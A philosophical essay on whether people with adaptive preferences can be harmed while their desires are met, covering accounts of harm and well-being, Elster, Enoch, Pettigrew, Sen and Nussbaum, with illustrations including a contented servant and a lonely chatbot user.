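# Adaptive Preferences and Harm to People Whose Desires Are Satisfied

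## What would it mean to harm someone who has what they want?

People often stop wanting what they cannot have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive, and since the early 1980s they have argued about whether someone who holds them, and gets what she wants, can still have been harmed. Much of the argument has been with economists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that economists came to treat a person's well-being as the satisfaction of her preferences, which they could infer from her choices, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. By that measure, a person who has learned to want very little is doing well as long as she gets it. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous, as Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, and the economist Amartya Sen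 and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticized them on other grounds. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes a concern among writers in the tradition Sen and Nussbaum founded that deprived people who adapt to their circumstances will report more well-being than those circumstances warrant.

Here are three cases. In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, cannot reach them, and walks off saying that they aren't ripe and that he doesn't need sour grapes. A woman has worked since childhood as a servant in a household she may not leave. Nobody has ever offered her another life, she does not want one, and she sincerely tells visitors that she is content. A man exchanges messages with a chatbot every evening. He gives it top marks on every feedback form, and he sees his friends less than he did a year ago.

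None of them complains, so if any of them has come to harm, asking them will not bring it to light.

### The comparative account of harm

Harm has something to do with well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Being good is different from being good for someone. In the encyclopedia's example, the serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

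On the comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Hanna, in *Harm*, states this in terms of possible worlds: an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. The closest world is, roughly, the way things would have gone had the event not happened and had as little else as possible been different. If W stands for well-being, then event E harms person S when

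W(S, with E) < W(S, without E)

and the size of the harm is the gap between the two. Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, rejects the account in the end but grants that it deals well with harms of deprivation, where someone loses by missing out on a good. Death is the standard example. The servant is not in pain either, so if she has come to harm, it is probably harm of this kind.

The main rival is a causal account, on which an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, show that this account's verdicts depend on what "bad state" means. If it means a state that is bad in itself, such as agony, then painless killing harms nobody, because being dead is not usually thought to be such a state. It could instead mean a state worse than the person's earlier one. Johansson and Risberg reply with the case of a boy who is recovering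 from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse than he was while ill, yet she has plainly harmed him. A before-and-after test would also go wrong about the servant, because she has never had more than she has now.

The comparative account has a well-known weakness. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would otherwise have been, so the comparative account implies that the Joker has not harmed him, even though the Joker could have left him alone. The head of the servant's household could offer the same defence if a crueller family would otherwise have taken her in. Johansson and Risberg propose dropping the comparison and saying only that an event harms someone when it adversely affects her well-being. This fits the cases better, but they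 don't analyse what it is to affect something adversely, which is much of what is in dispute in the servant's case. The comparative account at least requires us to name an event and an alternative to it.

The answer depends a good deal on which event is being assessed. The servant's confinement may have harmed her, while her growing contentment with it may have spared her years of misery. The answer also depends on whether the question is about harm overall or harm in some respect. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. With her bonus, she may be better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. The chatbot user might likewise lose something in friendship but gain more in some other way.

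The definition does not specify W. Two people could agree on every fact about the servant and both accept the comparative account, yet disagree about whether she has come to harm, because they disagree about what makes a life go well. Johansson and Risberg's alternative has the same gap.

### Three accounts of well-being

Most philosophers divide theories of well-being as Derek Parfit did in 1984, into hedonist, desire and objective-list accounts, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

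Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. On this view, if the servant's contentment is pleasant and lasting, her life is going well to that extent, and her confinement has harmed her only if a freer life would have given her a better balance. The fox has lost whatever pleasure the grapes would have given him, though his scorn for them has spared him some disappointment. As for the user, a hedonist must compare his evenings with the chatbot to the evenings he would otherwise have had, and cannot count his lack of friends as a loss in itself. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine challenges hedonism. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, and you would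 not know that you were on it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, which suggests that something besides experience matters. Hedonists have replies, and the encyclopedia warns against dismissing them because of this one example.

On the desire account, a person's well-being consists in getting what she wants, and satisfying a stronger desire benefits her more. The three cases are awkward for this account. Going without the grapes frustrates the fox's desire if he is only pretending not to want them, but not if he has really stopped wanting them. The servant wants the life she has. The user wants his evening conversations and gets them, and losing his friends makes him worse off only to the extent that he still wants their company. Heathwood is sympathetic to the account, but in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* he lists adaptation among the objections that remain open. Someone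 who adapts her desires to her predicament gets everything she wants, yet this seems unfortunate, and the desire theorist may be unable to explain why.

An informed-desire account, the usual first repair, counts only what a person would want with full information and clear thinking. The encyclopedia supports it with the example of an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and is now free to stay, or to work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the outside jobs, and it seems quite possible that he would have been better off leaving. The servant's contentment may rest on similar ignorance, but she might still want to stay if she knew the facts. John Rawls's imaginary mathematician, likewise, might keep her overriding wish to count blades of grass even when fully informed about her options.

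On an objective-list account, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them, commonly including knowledge, friendship and health. This makes the cases easy to judge. The fox is worse off for missing a nourishing meal, whatever he thinks of grapes. The servant is badly off to the extent that she lacks the goods on the list, and her contentment makes up for that only if contentment is on the list and weighs enough. The user is worse off for losing friendships, despite his ratings, and a defender of the chatbot would have to point to some other good, perhaps knowledge, that outweighs that loss.

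Objective list theories face a charge of élitism. It can seem presumptuous to tell people that their lives lack goods in which they have no interest, and Peter Railton called any view on which a person's good might hold no appeal for her "an intolerably alienated conception" of it. Some philosophers therefore adopt a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also wants or enjoys them. This softens the charge but brings back the original difficulty. If the servant has no wish for an education, the hybrid view implies that one would have benefited her only if she would have come to want or enjoy it.

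### Satisfied, and as well off as possible

The word "satisfied" is confusing here because it has two meanings. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing is the case, while feeling satisfied is a state of mind, and either can occur without the other. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what is believed to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it, so Parfit's desire is satisfied but he feels nothing. Parfit thought it implausible that this made his life go better, and some desire theorists now add that the person must be aware of the outcome. The chatbot user may be in the opposite position. If he wants someone who cares about him, and the program cannot care about anyone, then he feels satisfied although his desire is unmet, and his ratings reflect how he feels rather than whether he has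 what he wants.

A person can also have everything she wants and still be worse off than she could have been. Suppose we score a life by adding the strength of each satisfied desire and subtracting the strength of each frustrated one, which is a simple form of what Heathwood calls a summative theory. The servant's only desire is for a secure place in the household, at strength 3, and she has it, so her score is 3. If she had been free, she would have wanted schooling at 6, a home of her own at 5 and foreign travel at 4, and would have got everything except the travel. Her score would have been 6 + 5 − 4 = 7, more than twice as high despite the unmet desire. So even a desire theorist can hold that confinement harmed her, by 4 points. If she had been confined but had gone on wanting the schooling, her score would have been 3 − 6 = −3, so giving up that desire benefited her by 6 points.

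This result seems to support the desire theorist, but it depends on adding up satisfied desires. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, points out that a person can increase her desire satisfaction by cultivating desires for things she already has or can easily get. Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he would always supply. Your score would climb daily, yet few people would accept the offer. A desire theorist can instead adopt a global version, which looks to a person's desires about her life as a whole. But the servant, asked which life she prefers, will name the one she is leading, and the 4 points of harm disappear, even though she would have answered differently had she grown up free. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues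 that in such cases the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another.

### What counts as an adaptive preference

In the minimal sense, an adaptive preference is a preference that a person forms for an available option because her options are limited. Her available options, or feasible set, are those she can in fact choose or believes she can. The limits must help explain the preference. If a woman with every career open to her chose domestic service, her preference would not be adaptive, even if it matched that of a servant who came to prefer the work because she had few alternatives.

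Many writers build more into the term than the minimal definition does. Breakey's central case is a person who scales back her desires to what is probable or at least possible. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) defines adaptation as unconscious. The minimal definition leaves open whether the person knows what is happening to her wants and whether the change is bad. A hill walker whose knees give out at seventy, and who comes to love the valleys, has an adaptive preference, but it is hard to see what anyone could regret about her new preference. If "adaptive" already meant "harmful" or "not her own", we could not ask whether an adaptive preference is harmful or her own, because the definition would have settled it.

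The servant fits the definition. The fox, Elster's model of adaptation, fits it less clearly, because he changes his opinion of these grapes and may like ripe ones as much as ever. The chatbot user may not fit it at all, because he could still call his friends when he began to prefer the program. Unless his options had already narrowed, his preference is not adaptive in the minimal sense, and any harm to him needs another explanation.

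### Badly off, worse off, wronged

A person is badly off if their level of well-being is low. On the comparative account, they are harmed if that level is lower than it would otherwise have been. A millionaire who loses half his fortune to fraud is harmed but not badly off. The servant might be badly off even if no event in her life made her worse off, because every other life within her reach was just as bad.

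Whether anyone wronged the servant depends on what people owe each other. Nobody wronged the fox, because the vine was too high. The Joker wronged Batman, even if Batman ended up better off as a result. The household may have wronged the servant by forbidding her to leave, even if nothing better awaited her outside.

None of this establishes by itself that anyone may intervene. The encyclopedia stresses that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and that one can hold a highly elitist view of the good life while strictly opposing interference with people for their own good. Someone might think that the user's evenings are bad for him but still his own business. Likewise, a desire theorist who thinks the servant is doing well can insist that the household unlock its doors, because she has a right to leave even if she would never use it.

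## What did Elster think was wrong with wanting only what one can get?

Utilitarians judge a policy by how much well-being it produces, and many of them count well-being as the satisfaction of wants. In his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, Elster asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies its members' wants if their circumstances shaped those wants. Suppose a farmer fences off the vine in Aesop's fable. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would say the fox loses nothing, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he can't get at them, so it would be odd for the farmer to use the fox's opinion to justify the fence.

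Elster thought that people wanting only what they can get was a problem for any theory of justice that relies on what people want. He included Rawls's theory, which measures people's shares in "primary goods" such as income and liberty, because even Rawls has to consult preferences to compare someone who has more of one primary good with someone who has more of another.

### How wants shrink

It is hard to live with strong desires for things one can't possibly have. Drawing on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, Elster thought that this tension sets off something like a drive that reduces a person's wants until the frustration eases. She doesn't choose the change, which happens "behind my back", as he put it, and she may not notice it. Her rulers may benefit from her contentment, but Elster thought she adapts because she would find it intolerable to go on wanting more, not because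 they benefit.

A person can also change her wants on purpose, which Elster called character planning. She notices that she is frustrated, works out why, and tries to want less or want something else, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. She is acting on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Elster did not object to this, and thought that someone who has deliberately taught herself to want only what she can get may be both satisfied and free.

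Adaptation and planning can also differ in their results. Adaptation tends to overshoot, leaving a person wanting less than she could have had, whereas a planner can aim to want exactly what she can get. Adaptation also usually lowers a person's opinion of the options that are out of reach, while planning raises her opinion of those that remain. In Elster's example, a man in a less than perfect marriage is adapting if he dwells on the defects of the wise and beautiful women who rejected him, and planning his character if he cultivates the good points of the woman who accepted him. These are only tendencies, and Elster conceded that in general one can tell adaptation from planning only by finding out how the want came about.

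Learning is one of several other processes that can leave a person wanting what she has. A farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city may move anyway and come to prefer it. Sending him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he has merely got used to the city, but won't by itself restore it if he has learned what city life is like. Elster wanted social decisions to give more weight to preferences that rest on experience of both lives, because preferences that change with every move can't help decide where the labourer should live. Elster admitted that reversibility is an imperfect way to tell habituation from learning, since some addictions are irreversible too.

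In precommitment, a person restricts her own options because of what she already wants. Some couples, for example, marry partly to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim. Their wish to stay together came before the restriction, so the match between what they want and the options they have left isn't suspicious, although over the years the marriage may come to sustain the wish.

Manipulation is the deliberate shaping of one person's wants by another. Elster condemned it outright as an attack on autonomy, but he doubted that it explains much of the contentment of the oppressed. The political theorist Steven Lukes had written that the supreme exercise of power is getting others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster replied, following the historian Paul Veyne, that rulers can instil convenient attitudes in their subjects only if they aren't trying to. That seems too strong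 as a general claim, since advertisers sometimes succeed in deliberately changing what people want.

Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about her situation, whereas adaptation changes how she values it. A man who misses a promotion is thinking wishfully if he decides that his superiors fear his ability, but he has formed an adaptive preference if he decides that the top job isn't worth having.

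### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's main argument against utilitarianism concerns Britain between 1750 and 1850. Historians had long disputed whether industrialisation raised or lowered the standard of living, using evidence about wages, employment, sickness and death. Elster pointed out that to judge welfare, historians also need to know what people wanted, because industry might have raised people's wants faster than their capacity to satisfy them.

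Elster imagined three states of society: pre-industrial life, industrial life as it was, and a further state in which industry benefits more people or benefits everyone more. What people want depends on which state they live in. The following totals are invented, but they fit his assumptions.

| | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | Further industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, given pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
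| Satisfaction, given industrial wants | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Before industrialisation, people live in what they judge to be the best of the three states, and they score 10. Afterwards they are less satisfied, scoring 8, and they long for the further state. Yet they would be miserable if they had to go back, because with their new wants the old life would score only 4.

A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot say whether industrialisation was a good thing, because the old life ranks higher by the old wants and the new life by the new ones. Rankings give no way to compare the 10 with the 8. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction can compare them, and has to recommend staying in the village. Elster found this unacceptable. People who begin to want more have been released from adaptive preferences, and he denied that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. If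 it did, we might as well solve social problems with tranquillisers. He quoted Friedrich Engels, who thought pre-industrial life cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

Elster stipulated the example and offered no evidence that workers really were less satisfied than their grandparents. He also saw how a utilitarian could respond. *The American Soldier*, a study published in 1949, had found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Those soldiers may have begun to want more, but the sociologist Robert Merton thought they had come to expect too much. If industrial workers were unhappy because of inflated hopes, a utilitarian could dismiss their unhappiness as the product of irrational beliefs. Elster suspected that even an accurate estimate of a modest chance can make someone acutely dissatisfied, but he had "less than perfect confidence" in this reply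 and acknowledged a gap in his argument.

The argument depends on the villagers being more satisfied than the workers, which Elster called an advantage in welfare. So even if the argument works, it doesn't show that adaptation made the villagers worse off. His objection is that they lacked something else of value. He wasn't entirely consistent about this, because he wrote in a footnote earlier in the essay that adaptive preferences detract from welfare as well as from freedom.

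### Telling adapted wants from autonomous ones

All of this requires some way to recognise an autonomous want, and Elster admitted he had none. "This I cannot provide," he wrote. He could list many processes that make wants non-autonomous, but he would not say that a want free of all of them must be autonomous. Instead, he offered narrower tests meant to detect adaptation.

The simplest test is freedom to do otherwise. If someone wants to do a thing and knows that she is free to do it or not, then a lack of alternatives cannot have shaped her want. The chatbot user passes if he knows that he can still call his friends. As Elster pointed out, a want that passes may still come from some other disreputable psychological mechanism. The servant doesn't pass, but this doesn't prove that she has adapted, because a person may want to stay in a room that happens to be locked. Her other wants may help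 to settle whether she has adapted. If she longed to travel and still said that she liked her work, that would be some evidence that she doesn't simply adjust her wants to her options.

For people who have lived under two different sets of options, Elster tentatively proposed a further condition. Write x P₁ y to mean that a person strictly prefers x to y when her feasible set is S₁, and x P₂ y to mean the same when it is S₂. Her preferences are autonomous only if there is no pair of options x and y, feasible or not, for which

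x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A strict preference may become indifference, or indifference a preference, but no strict preference may be reversed. Suppose the fox can at first reach every kind of fruit and prefers grapes to raspberries and raspberries to strawberries. Then the grapes go out of reach, and his ranking changes in one of these ways.

| New ranking | Strict preferences reversed | Meets the condition? |
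|---|---|---|
| Grapes and raspberries equal, strawberries last | None | Yes |
| Raspberries, then grapes, then strawberries | Grapes over raspberries | No |
| Strawberries, then raspberries, then grapes | All three | No |

In the top row, the fox no longer minds about the grapes, which is all he needs to be content with raspberries. In the middle row, he goes further and ranks the grapes below the fruit he can get, which is the overshooting Elster expected of adaptation. The last row is even stranger, because losing the grapes gave him no reason to change his mind about raspberries and strawberries.

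In an example of Elster's, a free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he still prefers freedom to imprisonment, but being a guard has moved from last to first in his ranking. Elster would have seen evidence of truly Stoic self-mastery if the man had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment and still ranked being a guard below both.

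By itself, the condition is too strict. Somebody who tries city life, discovers that she was wrong about it and now prefers it to the farm has reversed a strict preference, yet this is the kind of learning that Elster wanted social decisions to respect. The condition has to apply only to changes caused by the options themselves, so we need to know what caused a change before we can apply it. It is also hard to apply to the servant, because she has only ever had one set of options and nobody knows how she would have ranked them if she had had another.

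### Covert influence

Ben Colburn agreed with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but thought Elster had not explained why. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, he argued that the problem is covert influence. A preference is covert when its true explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it. In the fable of the sour grapes, for example, the fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he admitted to himself that he despises them only because he can't reach them.

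Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, then tested some simpler explanations. On some readings, Elster objects to adaptation because it is a merely causal process. But hearing Handel may cause someone to want more Handel, and there is nothing wrong with that. The influence of other people does not explain the problem either, since a friend who lends you a recording hoping to get you hooked does you no wrong, while an addiction that nobody else induced can be as bad as any. The word "necessarily" is meant to distinguish the harmless cases from the bad ones more accurately. You may never have noticed that your friend's recording gave you a taste for Handel, but you could find out and go on listening happily.

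In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replied that *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. He suspected that Colburn had confused the cause of a preference with its justification, since either can be called the reason for it. He discusses a woman who learns the real cause of her preference for ice cream and keeps the preference. Even before she knew the cause, she may have had a good reason to eat ice cream. Bruckner also distinguishes what first produced a preference from what now sustains it, since the hidden cause may have stopped having any effect long ago. In earlier work he had defended adaptive preferences more generally, provided that they survive reflection on their content and origins.

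One could revise the proposal so that a covert preference is defective only if the person would repudiate it on learning its cause, and Bruckner reports signs that Colburn has some sympathy for this condition. The revision would handle the ice cream case, but it would work less well for the servant. If she has adapted thoroughly enough, she could learn exactly how she came to be content and reply that she is lucky to be suited to her life.

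### Injustice in the history of a preference

Cases like hers led Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, to look beyond the person's own point of view. His central example is a young woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and who prefers this arrangement. Enoch thinks of an autonomous person as the author of her own life, and he separates two values that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and nonalienation is having the matter settled by one's own values and deep commitments. Nobody overrules the woman when she leaves food for her husband, so her sovereignty may be intact. But Enoch thinks she lacks nonalienation, even if she never feels alienated.

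Enoch first sets aside cases that only look like adaptation. A teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she has no great musical talent and studies philosophy. She hasn't yet adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. She adapts only if she comes to think that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. That change is to some degree irrational, because she makes it for the wrong kind of reason. She has learned nothing new about music or philosophy, and her only reason for the new preference is that having it will make her happier. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because somebody is paying you to believe it. He adds that adapting may still be sensible, and that a preference formed in this way may be no less her own.

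A preference may not be a person's own even if she feels no conflict about it. The hungry woman may approve of her self-denial, and approve of approving of it, and Enoch takes this as a sign of how deep the oppression has gone. Her case is a problem for the idea, best known from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that we act autonomously when we act on desires that we also want to have. Enoch also argues against the view that nobody could autonomously want anything so bad. He imagines a woman who makes the same sacrifice out of pure love, in a place where nobody expects it of wives. Her choice seems to be her own, even if it is unwise.

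That leaves the history of the preference, which Enoch assesses in moral terms. He proposes that an important class of non-autonomous preferences consists of those "shaped (in the appropriate way) under the causal influence of unjust conditions", meaning conditions that violate the rights or entitlements of the person who has the preferences. He doesn't offer this as a definition of autonomy, and he allows that a preference may be non-autonomous for other reasons. Autonomy also comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the graver the injustice and the more it shaped the preference. A person can sometimes make such a preference her own by autonomously endorsing it later, perhaps after understanding where it came from.

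Enoch needs the phrase "in the appropriate way" to rule out some cases in which an injustice causes a preference. He imagines being kidnapped and locked for years in a room with a piano, which he comes to love playing. His captivity was unjust and caused his love of the piano, but the love seems to be his own. Enoch says the injustice was incidental to it. He admits that he has no general account of when an injustice is incidental, and relies on our recognising such cases when we see them.

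Enoch's criterion and Elster's theory give different verdicts on people whom nobody has wronged. Suppose a hill walker's knees give out and, without noticing, she comes to think that hills were never worth the climb. Elster would find her new preference suspect, but it passes Enoch's criterion because nobody owed her better knees. The fox's preference passes too, unless, as Enoch suggests, Aesop wronged the fox by taking away grapes that were rightfully his for the sake of the story. Both philosophers would find the servant's preference suspect, provided that her confinement violated her rights and did much to shape what she wants.

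### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't overcome police intimidation and street attacks that way, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. In time he comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could defeat the homophobia alone. Oppression narrowed his options and his preference changed as a result, as Enoch's criterion requires, but Pettigrew hesitates to deny that the new preference is the man's own.

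Enoch could reply that the man has made the preference his own through years of living by it, or that the oppression did not shape it in the appropriate way. The second reply is less convincing here than it was with the piano, because the man joined the group to fight the injustice, so the link between the injustice and his preference is hardly incidental. Either way, we seem to judge first that the preference is his and then adjust the criterion to fit.

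Pettigrew also suspects that the criterion is circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and offers men roles that reward self-interest. The women grow up somewhat altruistic and the men somewhat selfish, neither to excess, and everyone gets a role that suits them. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are really their own, but Enoch's criterion makes that depend on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter. This is a serious problem where the only possible injustice lies in how preferences are shaped. It matters less for the servant, because we can object to a rule that forbids her to leave even if we haven't decided whether her contentment is her own.

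Pettigrew takes up a related question in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA. He asks why some preferences formed under unjust pressure can support valid consent while others can't. Suppose your family punished you throughout childhood for wanting anything for yourself, you became wholly unselfish as a result, and you now give a visitor an ornament for that reason. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong for the visitor to accept. In another example, Holt never wanted children but has one because society penalises the childless and Holt's partner keeps pressing. Raising the child changes Holt's mind, and games that had seemed dull and repetitive come to seem part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective.

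Both preferences grew out of unjust pressure, so he attributes the difference to how each was formed. Punishment left you little room to decide for yourself whether to be unselfish. Holt was pushed into parenthood, but then paid close attention to it and was free to make up their own mind. A person also needs the means to think differently, so Pettigrew doubts the consent of a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery because everyone around her has always taught that only a productive life has value. The servant knows her work better than anyone, much as Holt knows parenthood, but like the patient, she may never have met a person who lived differently.

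### Whose preference, and whose good?

Pettigrew is writing about consent and interference, and someone's consent can be flawed without anything being wrong with her life. In his 2024 paper, he describes a society that lets boys grow up without criticism or restraint, because it believes men are innately wise, and raises girls with ordinary discipline, because it thinks less of them. The women end up with better values than the men. Even if Enoch were right that injustice had made those values less than fully the women's own, living by them could still be good for the women. Conversely, the woman who starves herself for love acts on a preference of her own and is still malnourished. Whether a preference is someone's own is therefore a separate question from whether satisfying it is good for her.

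Colburn tries to join them. In his 2015 chapter he defines an authentic preference as one whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better, and he argues that these are the preferences without covert explanations. His example is a woman who responds to sexism at work by giving up her ambition to run the company and sincerely preferring a lesser job. His view allows that getting the lesser job does not make her life go well. But it also implies that if the servant's wish for a secure place in the household has a covert explanation, having the place does her no good so far as that wish is concerned, and the family could turn her out against her will without making her worse off in that respect. She would no doubt lose food and shelter, which she wants for other reasons, but it still seems wrong to ignore the wish itself when judging how badly she is harmed.

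Enoch doubts that a desire account should discount such wants. If a desire is like an itch, its history doesn't affect whether satisfying it helps. If a desire is a response to something good about its object, its history may matter, but then it is unclear why well-being should depend on the desire rather than directly on that good. He prefers to count autonomy among the things that make a life go better. On this view, the hungry woman's choices lack some value because injustice shaped them, and this is a loss to her even if she would have chosen the same way without it.

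On that view, the comparative account can count shaping her preferences as a harm in at least one respect, though whether it harmed her overall depends on what else she gained or lost. The same reasoning applies to Elster's villagers, who are 2 points more satisfied than the industrial workers in the invented figures. If autonomy is part of well-being and the workers' gain in autonomy is worth more than 2 points, someone who kept the villagers from industrial life would have harmed them. If autonomy is valuable but not part of well-being, that person would have left them better off, though less autonomous.

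## Why did Sen and Nussbaum refuse to measure well-being by satisfaction?

Elster objected to how people form their wants. Sen, who had written about poverty and famine, was more concerned with what happens when a government adds those wants up. A government that measures well-being by satisfaction may rank a hungry man who has accepted his hunger as better off than a comfortable man who is furious about his tax bill.

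### Sen's argument

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) pointed out that economists had used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or choice. They had treated utility in each sense either as what makes a life go well or only as a way of valuing other things, such as a basket of goods. Sen thought that none of these six combinations was much use as an account of well-being.

Sen accepted that happiness is part of what makes a life go well, but denied that it is all that does. He imagined someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill, whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot, and asked whether we can really believe that he is doing well. A committed hedonist can say yes, so the example doesn't refute hedonism, but it shows that a hedonist has to accept that such a person is doing well.

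Contentment is also a poor guide to what people value. Sen noted that there is nothing odd about saying that you still value something but have learned to be happy without it. A woman might become easier to please after some years of confinement, yet still rank freedom above confinement, as she has all her life.

| | Satisfaction she gets, or would get, from freedom | Satisfaction she gets, or would get, from confinement |
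|---|---|---|
| While she is free | 8 | 3 |
| After years of confinement | 12 | 9 |

If satisfaction is what makes a life go well, confinement has improved her life, from 8 to 9. If satisfaction only serves to rank lives, confinement has made her life worse, because freedom scores higher in both rows. Sen's own example has the same structure in reverse, with a person who gets better goods and becomes harder to please. A desire theorist might conclude that we should go by the woman's ranking. That works as long as she keeps that ranking, but the servant may not have kept hers.

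Sen's main objection to measuring well-being by desire is that it is unfair to the poor. People whom life has defeated lack "the courage to desire" what better-placed people expect. Suppose a council can pay for one improvement to the servant's household. The servant wants a second blanket, at strength 2, and the head of the household wants a second bathroom, at strength 7. A council that goes by strength of desire will build the bathroom. The servant has learned to ask for little because she has had little for years, and the council now treats her modesty as a reason to give her less. It can't justify this by pointing out that her few desires are fulfilled. Sen wrote that fulfilling such "disciplined desires" is no great success, and that it can't be treated like fulfilling the demanding desires of the better placed.

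The economist Lionel Robbins seems to have doubted that anyone could scientifically compare the strength of two people's desires. Sen was willing to suppose that it could be done, but he thought the results would be distorted, because a weak desire may show only that a person has no hope of getting the thing and fears disappointment. What she would value on "serious and fearless reflection" may be quite different.

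He also argued that desire is not the source of value. It would be strange to say that you value your garden because you desire it, since normally you desire a thing because you value it. But this argument is about how people justify their wants to themselves, while a desire theorist is explaining what makes a life good for the person living it. Sen allowed in a footnote that the case may be different for other people's desires, since someone else's desire can be a good reason to want it fulfilled. The argument about fairness doesn't depend on this argument about value.

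Sen thought that economists had confused choosing with benefiting. People may choose something for the sake of a football team or a great-aunt rather than for their own benefit. We also can't tell from people's choices how one person's well-being compares with another's.

### How this differs from Elster's objection

As Ingrid Robeyns explains in the chapter that LibreTexts reproduces, Elster's notion of adaptation refers only to a process and involves no objective notion of well-being. Sen's objection depends very little on the process. A man who lives in hunger might deliberately train himself, as a Stoic might, to want no more than he has. Elster thought such a person could be both satisfied and free, but Sen would still say his standard of living is low, because he is hungry. By contrast, Elster would suspect the new preference of the hill walker who comes to despise hills without noticing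 the change, whereas Sen would ask what she can still do, and she can do most things.

Elster and Sen also disagree about how deep the change usually goes. Elster's fox lowers his opinion of the grapes, while Sen's underdog may still value what she has stopped desiring. If so, her values are intact, and the mistake is using her desires to measure them. So Sen needed something better to measure than desire, but he didn't need a theory of autonomy, which Elster admitted he couldn't provide.

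### What a person can do and be

Sen also rejected the alternative of counting possessions, using the case of two poor men. One has a higher income and eats more, but he also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is weaker and more undernourished than the other. Sen thought it obvious that the richer man's standard of living is lower. For Sen, what matters is the life people manage to lead with their goods. He used the term "functionings" for the conditions of life a person may achieve, such as being well nourished, and "capabilities" for her ability to achieve them. In later work he explained why the idea of capabilities is needed by comparing a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

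Elster had said that historians couldn't judge the welfare of industrial workers without knowing what the workers wanted. Sen noted that in Britain the death rate fell steadily between 1780 and 1820, while the working class grew hardly any richer, and that between 1820 and 1840 the working class grew a little richer, but the death rate stopped falling and began to rise. A historian would rank the two periods differently by wages than by death rates, but could use either measure without knowing the workers' desires.

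Once there are several things of value, someone has to put them together. Sen began with a rule that he called the dominance partial ordering:

life x is better than life y if x has more of at least one valuable thing and no less of any other.

The dominance rule needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of lives unranked. Suppose freedom would give the servant more schooling, more movement and better health. She would be better off free under this rule only if she lost nothing else of value. Since Sen counted happiness among the valuable things, the rule can't rank the two lives if she would be less content when free. We would then have to weigh her contentment against the other gains, and anyone who thinks contentment outweighs them can still say she is better off where she is.

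### Jayamma at the brick kiln

Nussbaum worked with Sen from 1986 at the World Institute for Development Economics Research and developed her own version of his approach, based partly on conversations with women in India. *Feminism and International Development* describes Jayamma, a woman in her mid-sixties who lives in a squatters' settlement in Trivandrum, Kerala. For about forty-five years she carried bricks. She balanced a plank on her head, stacked twenty bricks on it, walked quickly to the kiln and handed the bricks over two at a time without twisting her neck. She carried 500 to 700 bricks in an eight-hour day and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did this work for a while, then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter, safer and paid up to twice as much. Employers never considered women for those jobs and never let them learn the skills.

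Jayamma's husband usually spent all his wages on tobacco, drink and meals out, so she supported the children and did the housework too. When he died, officials refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, although they refused to support her. One granddaughter has a nursing diploma but would have to pay 2,500 rupees up front for a chance at a hospital job. Jayamma would have had to carry bricks for at least 500 days to earn that much.

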